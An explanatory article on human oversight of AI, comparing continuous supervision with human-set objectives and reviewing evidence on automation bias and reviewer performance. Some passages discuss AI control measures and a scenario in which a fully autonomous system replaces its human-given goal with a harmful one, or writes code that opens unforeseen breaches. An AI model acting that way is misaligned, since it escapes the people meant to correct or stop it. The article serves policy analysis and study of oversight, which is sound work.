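# Human oversight of AI systems: when continuous supervision is needed and when a human-set objective is enough

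## What do the two positions say, and what counts as human oversight?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system while it is in use and have the knowledge, authority and means to correct or stop it. Governments and companies ask for oversight in areas such as credit scoring, driving, medical diagnosis and the use of weapons. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act legally requires it for high-risk systems. Governments and companies agree much less on how much oversight a system needs.

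One position in AI policy holds that a person must supervise an AI system for as long as it runs, either approving its actions or watching them as they happen. The other holds that people only need to set the system's objective and limits, and that closer supervision should depend on how much harm an error could do.

The case for continuous supervision starts from the fact that nobody can write instructions for every situation a system will meet. A person who is present when the system acts can notice that the instructions do not fit the case. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that some ongoing human involvement is necessary to the extent that people have not fully defined the limits in advance. It also cites Mitchell and colleagues, who argued in the same year that nobody should build fully autonomous general systems. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a lawyer's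 commentary on the EU rules published by In Principle, argues that even where a machine outperforms people at a task, only people can understand the wider context in which it operates.

Defenders of the human-set objective reply that a person who chooses the goal, sets the prohibitions and can change both is already in charge. Approving every step adds delay and may add no judgement. Some machinery also works too fast for anyone to follow. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, where engineers define the limits, write them into the controller and leave it alone. The position can also apply to systems unlike fuel injection, because it requires only that human attention is scarce, so people should use it where a mistake would do serious harm.

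Manheim (2018) accepted that a human in the loop is critical for preventing well-known failures of machine learning, but also that it is "not a practical solution". Manheim reviewed alternatives including provable safety envelopes and circuit breakers. A provable safety envelope is a boundary that the system demonstrably cannot cross, and engineers can build one only when they fully know how the system behaves. A circuit breaker stops the system without needing any model of it. Manheim's own proposal falls between these two and uses envelopes that are based on rules of thumb, change over time and leave room for human oversight.

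A company that uses an AI system to pay its suppliers could oversee it in either way. The system compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, then sends the money. Under continuous supervision, a clerk checks every invoice the system has matched and releases the payment, or watches the queue of outgoing payments and stops any that look wrong. Under a human-set objective, the finance manager does most of the oversight work before the first payment goes out. The manager tells the system to pay valid invoices by their due date, gives it a list of approved suppliers, forbids transfers to any bank account that changed in the past month, and sets a limit of, say, 5,000 euros above which a person must sign. After that, the manager reviews a sample of payments each month and adjusts the limit. A defender of this arrangement would point out that the company can deduct a double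 payment to a regular supplier from the next month's bill, while a defender of continuous supervision would point to payments to fraudsters that the company cannot recover.

### The language of loops

Most writing on the subject describes such arrangements with a metaphor, a loop of decisions that a person can stand in, on or outside. The EU's version of it comes from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission set up and which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. Pratesi and Siebert, in *Human Agency and Oversight*, reproduce the group's definitions:

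- A **human in the loop** can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group added at once that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable".
- A **human on the loop** can intervene during the system's design cycle and monitors its operation.
- A **human in command** oversees the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it. That includes deciding not to use it in a particular situation.

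The clerk who releases each payment is in the loop, and the clerk who watches the queue is on the loop. A finance director who lets the system pay electricity bills but not consultants' fees is in command. In Principle illustrates this last role with a system that decides on salary rises. The people in command check that the system as a whole keeps to a defined level of parity, rather than reviewing individual rises. That check would not help an employee whom the system wrongly refused a rise, as long as the system met the parity level overall.

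The group also wrote that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs. This makes oversight one safeguard among several, and others can partly replace it. The second position depends on this concession, and the first has to deny or at least restrict it.

These definitions are loose. "Can intervene in every decision cycle" does not specify whether the person must act before anything happens, so a clerk who can only veto each payment might count as in the loop. Others also use the terms differently from the Expert Group. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes the common usage, in which people in the loop are an active part of the system's operating cycle and people on the loop are mainly supervisors who step in when necessary. This usage leaves out work during the design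 phase, which is half of the group's definition of "on the loop". Two organisations can therefore both promise a human on the loop but give that person quite different jobs.

### Gates, switches and advance limits

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose replacing the spatial picture with a causal one. Their test amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the process cannot produce an effective decision without the person's contribution, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the system produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them, the person is on the loop and works as a switch.

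If the company's rules require a clerk's signature before money moves, each payment depends on that signature, even if signing has become routine and the clerk reads little. A clerk who watches the queue and lets everything through makes no causal difference to those payments. But the clerk would have stopped a faulty payment, and Baum and Laux count this readiness as a large part of effective oversight.

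Baum and Laux call oversight synchronous when a person can intervene before a particular output takes effect, and asynchronous when the person reviews past behaviour and can correct only what the system does next. Synchronous oversight can be slow, as when the system holds all payments until the evening and the clerk checks the batch before it is sent. The manager's monthly sample is asynchronous because the payments have already gone out.

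In Baum and Laux's third mode, anticipatory oversight, a person sets permissions, prohibitions and thresholds before the system acts and does not watch it act. Because every design choice constrains later behaviour, they set two requirements to distinguish this mode from ordinary engineering. The limits must apply to a live process in a specific setting and, most importantly, people must be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits in response. The 5,000-euro ceiling meets both requirements, while a choice that the developer made once and nobody can revisit counts only as design. To place anticipatory oversight in time, they distinguish the running time of the provider, which develops or supplies the system, from that of the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. A manager who changes the ceiling between payment runs acts outside the deployer's running time but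 within the provider's, which lasts until the system is decommissioned.

One machine can combine all of these. In Baum and Laux's example, an autonomous car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, so the person inside is a gate for lane changes. The car picks its own route around traffic unless the person overrides it, so the same person is a switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, but a person who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity or trigger distance, perhaps within a range set by law, exercises anticipatory oversight of it. Whether the car has a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant.

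People also partly choose where one process ends and another begins. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. Management can treat the inspector as overseeing the line, or treat the line and the inspector as a single system with a human in the loop. They add that this choice can affect how the company runs the line.

Baum and Laux call someone a "human overseer" only if that person is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor consciously and to intervene so as to reduce the risks substantially. (They concede that no one has a settled measure of "substantially".) A clerk who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day without looking is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything. Baum and Laux also hold that oversight is always a switch, meaning a power to intervene in a process that can run without the overseer, because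 a person whose approval the process needs is part of the process. The same person can both run the process and oversee it, but the roles conflict because running the process makes the person more familiar with it and takes away some critical distance. This is a problem for the first position in its simplest form, because a rule that a human must approve every action guarantees a gate, and supervision has to be provided separately.

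Baum and Laux argue that effective oversight needs an assessment at least partly independent of the system under scrutiny. They contrast a radiologist, who looks at the mammogram and the patient's history as well as the abnormalities an AI system has flagged, with a surgeon who sees the boundaries between tissues only through an AI system's augmented-reality overlay. The surgeon could not form the same judgement without the machine. In the accounts department, the equivalent contrast is between a clerk who opens the original invoice and one who sees only the system's summary.

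### Ten levels of automation

An older tradition, dating back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), ranks human involvement by degree. Their *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* studied remotely operated undersea vehicles that are partly autonomous and supervised by a human operator. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens developed the study's ten-level scale and applied it separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A company could therefore automate reading invoices almost completely but paying them hardly at all. The levels for decisions and actions are as follows.

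| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
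| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program selects this |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Baum and Laux argue that the human role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6, from a gate that must approve each action to a switch that can stop it, although the step is only one increment on the scale. If the clerk goes to lunch, payments wait at level 5 but go out at level 6. An inattentive clerk therefore causes late payments at level 5 and wrong payments at level 6, and which is worse depends on what the system does.

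Manheim and Homewood report further objections to thinking in levels of automation, including that people lose track of the situation as automation increases. They think such scales focus on who decides and who acts, and overlook the harder work of understanding what is going on.

### Control as distinct from oversight

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight. *Control* is operational and happens before or during the system's work, with the aim of preventing failures. *Oversight* belongs to policy and governance, or comes after the fact, and often serves to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to prevent future ones. Appeals, incident reports and liability for damage are all oversight. They call the two together *supervision*. A limit fixed in advance, which Manheim and Homewood class as control, can be a form of oversight for Baum and Laux.

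The distinction matters because detecting a problem does not stop it. A clerk who spots a forged invoice still needs a way to hold the payment, and all oversight meant to prevent harm relies on some control of this sort. Manheim and Homewood also argue that preset limits are enough without a person only if the designers have formally described all the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limits must hold. Designers cannot set such limits if the context changes or the system's range of actions is open-ended. A program that can only send transfers to listed suppliers comes fairly close to meeting this condition. An AI agent, which plans and carries out several steps towards a goal using tools such as a browser or a database, is usually much further from it.

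### Whose objectives?

The second position assumes that people have actually set the objective. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, originally defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. On 8 November 2023, the OECD's Council replaced that phrase with "for explicit or implicit objectives". Under the revised definition, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs, which now also include content.

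In an explanatory memorandum, the OECD (2024) presented the revision as a clarification to keep the definition relevant and technically sound, and nothing in the new text implies that machines choose their own purposes. The Recommendation still asks for a capacity for human oversight. In May 2024 the Council also revised it to call for people to be able, as appropriate, to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways.

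An implicit objective may be one that nobody wrote down. If the company trains its payment system on ten years of invoices that clerks approved, the system may learn to pay what those clerks tended to pay, including invoices they should have rejected. The manager may believe the objective is "pay valid invoices", but somebody has to check whether the system learned that.

### When, how often and over what

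Most people on either side would accept some of the other's methods. The manager's ceiling adds a gate to a system that otherwise runs on limits set in advance, and the clerk who approves each invoice applies criteria that somebody set earlier. The two sides disagree about when and how often humans should exercise judgement, and about what they should judge. The clerk judges each payment just before it goes out, throughout the day, while the manager judges a whole class of payments in advance and again at each revision. Baum and Laux distinguish two questions, whether this decision was acceptable and whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough. Someone who handles one question well may still handle the other badly. A careful clerk can approve forty plausible invoices from the same supplier, each just under 5,000 euros, and never ask why the ceiling allows it, while a manager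 who sets sensible limits will not see the one absurd invoice that falls within them.

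## Why might AI need a person watching throughout?

The reasons people give for human oversight justify different amounts of it. Some would justify having a person approve every action, others giving a person the power to step in, and others only letting people decide what a system is for and whether to use it. Four arguments recur in the literature.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
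| Missed errors | Testing cannot cover every situation a system will meet. A person who is present can notice a failure that testing missed. | A person should check the system while it runs. |
| Answerability | Someone must answer for serious harm. People can answer only for what they can foresee and control. | Someone must know the system well enough, and control it enough, to answer for it. |
| A human decision | A serious decision about a person should respond to that person's circumstances. Only a human being can do this properly. | A human being should make the decision. |
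| Changing course | People may set the wrong goals, or come to want different ones. If nobody can stop or redirect a system, such mistakes become permanent. | Society should keep the power to stop or redirect AI systems. |

### Errors that testing missed

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people have to assess an AI agent's actions while it is running. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail. Testing behaviour over many steps costs much more than testing single answers, and most organisations that deploy agents cannot afford to do it reliably. Reviewing only the finished output also misses some errors.

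*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from 1980, during the Cold War, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the alarm ended only when people compared different warning systems and found the error. To do this, they needed a second source of information and enough time before anyone did something irreversible, but they did not need to approve every radar reading. The example therefore supports giving people the power to intervene before an irreversible action rather than having them supervise every step.

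The best objection to continuous supervision is that the person watching may still miss the error. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi accept this, and argue that long use of AI systems wears down the attention and skill that supervisors need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says a human in the loop is important in finance, healthcare and policing, but often impractical, as in a chat application with millions of users. It adds that human bias and error can compound the system's own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, and that fewer approvals be required as an agent proves reliable.

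Another approach is to limit how many actions in a row an agent may take on its own, as Osogami (2025) proposes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*. Osogami reasons that developers can identify and exclude harmful single actions, and that a few actions together are not much riskier, but that nobody can be sure about thousands or millions of them. In the simplest version, if all sequences of up to T − 1 actions are known to carry very low risk, then sequences of up to T actions carry low risk and regulators can allow them. Because "low" is weaker than "very low", regulators would need new evidence before each further extension. The proposal is meant to prevent human extinction and irreversible catastrophe, and it fits everyday systems less well, since in a payment system, for example, a single transfer can be fraudulent.

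### Someone to answer for the harm

Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this rule fails for learning machines, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict their behavior, even in principle. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot resolve.

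This argument does not by itself show that AI needs a supervisor, but others add that a person supervising the system can fill the gap. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, explain that liability serves to compensate victims and deter wrongdoing, and that so far only humans can compensate victims or be deterred. In their example, a doctor reviews and confirms an AI system's diagnosis, and is therefore responsible for the treatment that follows.

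AI agents make the gap harder to close. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. The user knows what the agent is for but may not know its weaknesses, while the developer knows the weaknesses but not the use. Reed and colleagues argue against holding users responsible merely because they chose the AI system as their means, since the law does not make people absolutely responsible for the human agents they appoint or the machines they buy. Legal responsibility in those cases depends on what people could foresee and what precautions they took.

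The seriousness of this problem depends on the kind of responsibility. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, whereas criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A legislature could therefore make a company pay for its system's mistakes even if nobody was watching, but it could not make an employee blameworthy in the same way.

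A supervisor who lacks knowledge or control may serve only to take the blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* borrows Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held accountable while a faulty system stays in use. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018 with a safety driver on board. Arbitrarily naming the driver as responsible would not have been enough, because the responsible person also needs suitable training and a car that technically allows them to act.

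The argument therefore supports letting someone who understands the system intervene, and holding someone responsible for the decision to use it. It supports requiring approval of every action only where the approver can judge each one. Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple and the rich people who can afford to ignore rules, which is a different remedy from hiring more supervisors.

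### A decision by a human being

This argument can require a person in every decision, but only in decisions about people. Nobody owes an invoice a human decision.

One argument for continuous supervision concerns empathy. Corrêa and colleagues describe a student who keeps doing badly in exams. A teacher talks to the student, learns of an undiagnosed illness or of siblings who need care, and offers a later deadline or another form of assessment. A system that applies the same standard to everyone would penalise the student for these difficulties. But a hurried or prejudiced teacher might do no better. Mitchell and colleagues grant in their 2025 paper that software doesn't get moody, hungry or tired and might treat people more consistently, although identical treatment can disadvantage those who need more help.

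The teacher also does not have to mark every paper for the student to benefit, but someone has to notice the problem, or hear the student's objection, in time to change the result. A legal right to human review can provide this power to intervene. Control over only the AI's purpose and use would not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that people who review only aggregate performance notice harm to individuals late.

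Another version of the argument does not depend on better results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that the Holy See, among others, objects to autonomous weapons on the grounds that it is wrong to let a machine control a person's life or death, however advanced the machine. A later review cannot undo a death, so this version requires a human decision before each use of lethal force. The most promising reply is that a commander who chooses the target and the conditions of an attack has already made that decision. Extending the principle to loans or exam marks would require a further argument, since a bank or a school can reconsider its decision.

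### The power to change course

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use a three-level scale of autonomy. A system at the lowest level achieves objectives that people set, one at the middle level also adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the highest level can develop its own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous when it reaches the highest level without responsible human oversight. They argue that humanity could face an existential threat if such a system replaced the goal people gave it with a harmful one. They also reject setting a date after which full autonomy would become acceptable, because some of their arguments have no time limit.

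They do not oppose autonomous AI below that level. The argument requires that people control a system's purpose and can stop it, and approving individual actions does not guarantee either. A hospital could have a doctor confirm every recommendation and still come to depend on a system it cannot practically replace. A stop button alone is also limited. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* classes oversight by a person who can only halt a system as "trivial monitoring", because the person cannot otherwise change what the system computes. Halting may prevent a disaster, but changing course also requires someone who can give the system a different goal or do the work without it.

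*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats most worries about AI agents as problems of alignment, meaning getting software to do what its user wants, and looks to the law on human agents to deal with effects on third parties. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that we can't count on alignment to reduce the need for supervision, because solving it would take advances nobody has demonstrated and because different users of a flexible system can want conflicting things. Even a perfectly obedient system might do something for its owner that everyone else wants stopped, so society would still need some power over its use.

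That power does not remove every danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that harmful users can exploit a system with little autonomy, and that well-meaning users can act on its bad advice.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Because of these concerns, Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face proposed in a 2025 paper that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They rank systems by how much the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next level, the model chooses between paths in the program, and at the level above that, it chooses how to use the tools that people have given it. One level below the top, a multi-step agent decides which functions to run, when and how, while people decide which functions exist. At the top level, the model writes and runs new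 code, and control passes to the system.

To connect these levels with risk, they collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They drew fourteen values from these statements, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how the benefits and risks for each would change as people gave up control. For privacy, safety, security and flexibility, they found that risk rises with autonomy. For efficiency and helpfulness, benefits and risks can both grow. For example, an agent with access to a bank account can shop for its user, but it can also empty the account.

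Safety gets worse because steps that look harmless on their own can combine badly, and because an agent can create processes that existing guardrails do not cover. For security, the paper sees a sharp change at the highest level of autonomy, where an agent writes its own code and can open breaches that developers did not foresee. Below that level, developers control the code the agent can use and can, for instance, block communication with third parties. The paper finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and favors semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

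This is a reasoned assessment of published claims, and it does not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. It makes it plausible that risk rises as people lose control, but cannot show how steeply. The scope of the proposed ban is also unclear. The definition covers systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", while the ranking mentions only writing and running new code, which ordinary coding agents already do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

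On either reading, the ban would not cover agents that choose their own steps from functions people have allowed. The paper is therefore an argument for limiting what an agent can do, and much of it is compatible with a human-set objective.

The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which cites the paper but proposes its own framework, distinguishes autonomy from agency. It defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement, and agency as the capacity to form and carry out intentions, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency but can run all day without supervision, while an agent with many tools may still ask its user before it acts. Developers can therefore choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. The essay describes five roles they can give the user: operator, collaborator,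 consultant, approver and observer.

The essay says autonomy brings serious risks as well as benefits, and it does not defend full autonomy. Its distinction still weakens the case that less supervision means more danger, because the danger also depends on what an unsupervised agent can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) likewise warns that holding very different agents to identical standards would create either needless barriers or dangerous gaps in oversight.

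### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what human control requires if presence is not enough. Their account of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, starts from cases where people are in the loop but control little, like the clerk who approves payments without looking. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes the same weakness in simply placing an operator in the military "kill chain". The operator has limited knowledge and little time, and the way the system presents information can bias the decision.

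They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, on which people control their actions if the process behind those actions responds to reasons and is their own. For autonomous systems this becomes two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment.
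- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the system's actions back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires the person to act at the same time as the system. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classic engineering control, which emphasises the causal connection between a controller and a machine. Tracking depends on whether the machine's behaviour would change as the controller's reasons and goals require. In the payment example, the finance manager wants to pay suppliers on time without paying fraudsters. The system tracks those reasons if it pays valid invoices by their due date and holds a payment when a supplier's bank details suddenly change. Tracing is satisfied if the manager knows which invoices the system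 tends to misread and accepts responsibility for the results. The company could therefore meet both conditions without anyone looking at most of the payments. A clerk who approves every payment without understanding the system would not satisfy tracing.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore hold that designers can and should combine high autonomy with human control. But their account does not answer the Holy See's objection, because someone who thinks a machine must never decide who dies will object even if the machine responds to good reasons.

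Critics also find the conditions hard to apply. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision-support software, notes that designers must first establish whose moral reasons count, and which ones. Kozlovski gives the example of a passenger who does not mind speeding a little, in a car that must also obey traffic law. Kozlovski also asks whether knowing how a system usually behaves is enough to "understand" it, or whether the person needs expert knowledge of its inner logic. The account leaves this open on purpose so that it can fit different settings, but a company could exploit the vagueness by calling a short training course sufficient.

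Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons do not always favour a single action. Suppose one job applicant has more experience and another has more original ideas, and nothing settles which matters more. A hiring system could identify every relevant reason, and those reasons still would not determine its choice. The manager responsible for the result could not point to a deciding reason either, so the problem affects tracing as well as tracking.

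The account also requires a system to track reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", which again raises the problem of testing. Users have less evidence that a general-purpose agent will respond to the right reasons when they are not watching than they have for a narrow payment program.

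## How well can people supervise AI?

Arguments for keeping a person present assume the person will notice when a system goes wrong and know what to do about it. Researchers have studied these abilities for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industry, and more recently in people who work with AI. People supervise less well than most oversight rules assume, although in some conditions they clearly improve the result.

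### Rare faults and fading skills

Someone who supervises a reliable system rarely sees anything go wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) points out that people are badly suited to this kind of work because they struggle to stay vigilant for rare signals. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash had a similar task with a single car.

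Boredom is one reason people supervise AI poorly. Another is that checking a system that has been right for months rarely finds anything, so it is rational to spend the time on other work. Sterz and colleagues therefore expect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it, to be especially likely with reliable systems. If nothing bad happens for a while, people fall into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A clerk may then fail to notice that the payment system has passed a forged invoice, or may release a payment because the system approved it, despite a delivery note showing that nothing arrived. Better systems make fewer errors, but people are more likely to miss the ones that remain.

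The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of the situation. Yet the operator is there for the cases the system cannot handle, which tend to be rare and difficult. A clerk who matched invoices by hand for ten years knows which suppliers bill late and what their paperwork normally looks like. A successor who has only released payments the system already matched may know neither, but will be on duty when the system fails.

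There is some evidence that this happens with AI. Gaube and colleagues cite a case study of skill erosion in an organisation that had automated mental work, and a multicentre observational study of endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies. Observational studies cannot fully rule out other causes. Deskilling is also hard to test in a laboratory because it develops over months or years, so most of the experiments below measure automation bias instead.

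### The arithmetic of rare errors

Even a reviewer who stays alert will raise mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. As an invented example, suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a person reviews them all. The reviewer catches 70% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That means catching 7 harmful actions, missing 3, and flagging about 500 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 72 is correct. At 30 seconds per action, the review takes about 83 hours, and somebody then has to investigate the flags.

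The share of flags that are real is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of actions that are harmful, c is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, and f is the share of harmless actions the reviewer wrongly flags. When p is very small, f matters most. A reviewer who caught all 10 harmful actions but still wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce about 510 flags with 10 real cases. If the reviewer caught only 7 but wrongly flagged 0.5%, there would be about 57 flags, and one in eight would be real.

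The 70% may also be too high. This reviewer sees a harmful action only about once every eight hours, and vigilance fades when harmful actions are that rare. An investigator who finds 71 false alarms for every real one may also stop taking flags seriously.

Catching one harmful action takes about 12 hours of review. A company might accept that to stop a 50,000-euro transfer it could never recover, but not to stop a reminder going to the wrong address. The company could also review fewer actions. If it can pick out 1,000 actions that contain 9 of the 10 harmful ones, the same reviewer would need about 8 hours, raise about 56 flags and catch 6 harmful actions on average. That saves 75 hours and misses, on average, less than one more harmful action, but the company has to know in advance which actions are more likely to be harmful.

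### Do people know when the machine is wrong?

A reviewer improves on a system only by overriding it when it is wrong and leaving it alone when it is right. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested whether people can do this with risk scores, which some US courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. They trained a model on past cases to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. They asked 554 members of the public, recruited online, to estimate this risk for 25 defendants each. They randomly assigned 250 participants to see only a profile of each defendant and the other 304 to see both the profile and the model's prediction.

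Participants earned more for accurate estimates. Each estimate scored 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant was rearrested or missed court and 0 otherwise. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.75 on each estimate. A false positive here is a defendant who was not rearrested and did not miss court, but whose estimated risk was high.

| Who made the prediction | Average score | False positive rate |
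|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People shown the model's prediction | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The model improved people's predictions, but people who adjusted the model's predictions mostly made them worse. Only 23.7% of those who saw the predictions outscored the model on their 25 cases. More confident participants did worse, and participants' ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw.

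The participants were members of the public who spent about 20 minutes on the task, and judges might do better. Judges do override such tools. Green and Chen report that when Kentucky required courts to consult a risk score, the tool recommended immediate release without a financial condition for 90% of defendants. The actual rate of such releases rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back towards its earlier level. Automation bias is therefore not the only way people respond to a machine, though these figures don't show that the judges were wrong.

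In a second experiment, described in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested whether a better design could help. They had 1,156 people predict outcomes for defendants and 732 predict whether borrowers would repay loans. Each person made 40 predictions, either alone or with the model's prediction shown in one of five ways. People did best when they had to make their own estimate before seeing the model's. Those who were told the true outcome after each case did not reliably do better than those who worked without the model. People did not adjust their reliance on the model to how well it performed under any of the conditions.

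Doctors know far more about their cases than these participants did, but wrong advice can sway them too. *AI Consilium*, a 2026 benchmark of AI second opinions, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians' answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with help from a language model. When the physicians' own answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched to the model's answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. But when the model was wrong, they resisted its advice in 92% of cases without supporting citations and only 35% with them. Some of this gap may not be due to the citations,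 because participants judged for themselves whether a source supported an answer, and wrong answers with convincing sources may also have been more plausible in other ways.

A randomised trial in lung pathology had more reassuring results. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI assistance, and assistance improved a diagnosis more often than it made one worse. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, and in 12 observations the trial recorded harm because a pathologist had adopted an AI error. Such harm occurred in only 0.2% of all assisted observations, but in one in ten of those where the AI was wrong. Because the AI was so often right, the overall rate is a poor measure of how well pathologists resist its errors.

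The timing of AI advice may matter for doctors, as it did for Green and Chen's participants. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), a study based on endocrinology cases, physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when the AI erred. They were more susceptible to its errors when its output came early and with little help in interpreting it. An employer can respond by asking reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, although this takes more of their time.

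### Where a reviewer adds something

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The analysis covers 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

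On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, and the two together reached 69%. The AI was also 73% accurate at classifying pictures of birds, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Designers often add explanations and confidence levels to help reviewers with that judgement, but these made no significant difference.

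This weakens the accuracy argument for human review as AI improves, because people will outperform it at fewer tasks. A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, fits the pattern. Clinicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but clinicians using AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

The meta-analysis is a limited guide to oversight because results varied greatly between experiments and average performance is a poor measure of how well people prevent rare disasters. A reviewer who wrongly overrides twenty harmless decisions and stops one catastrophe would lower a system's accuracy and still be worth employing. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The meta-analysis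 therefore provides much stronger evidence against having a person recheck everything than against giving people the parts of a task they do best.

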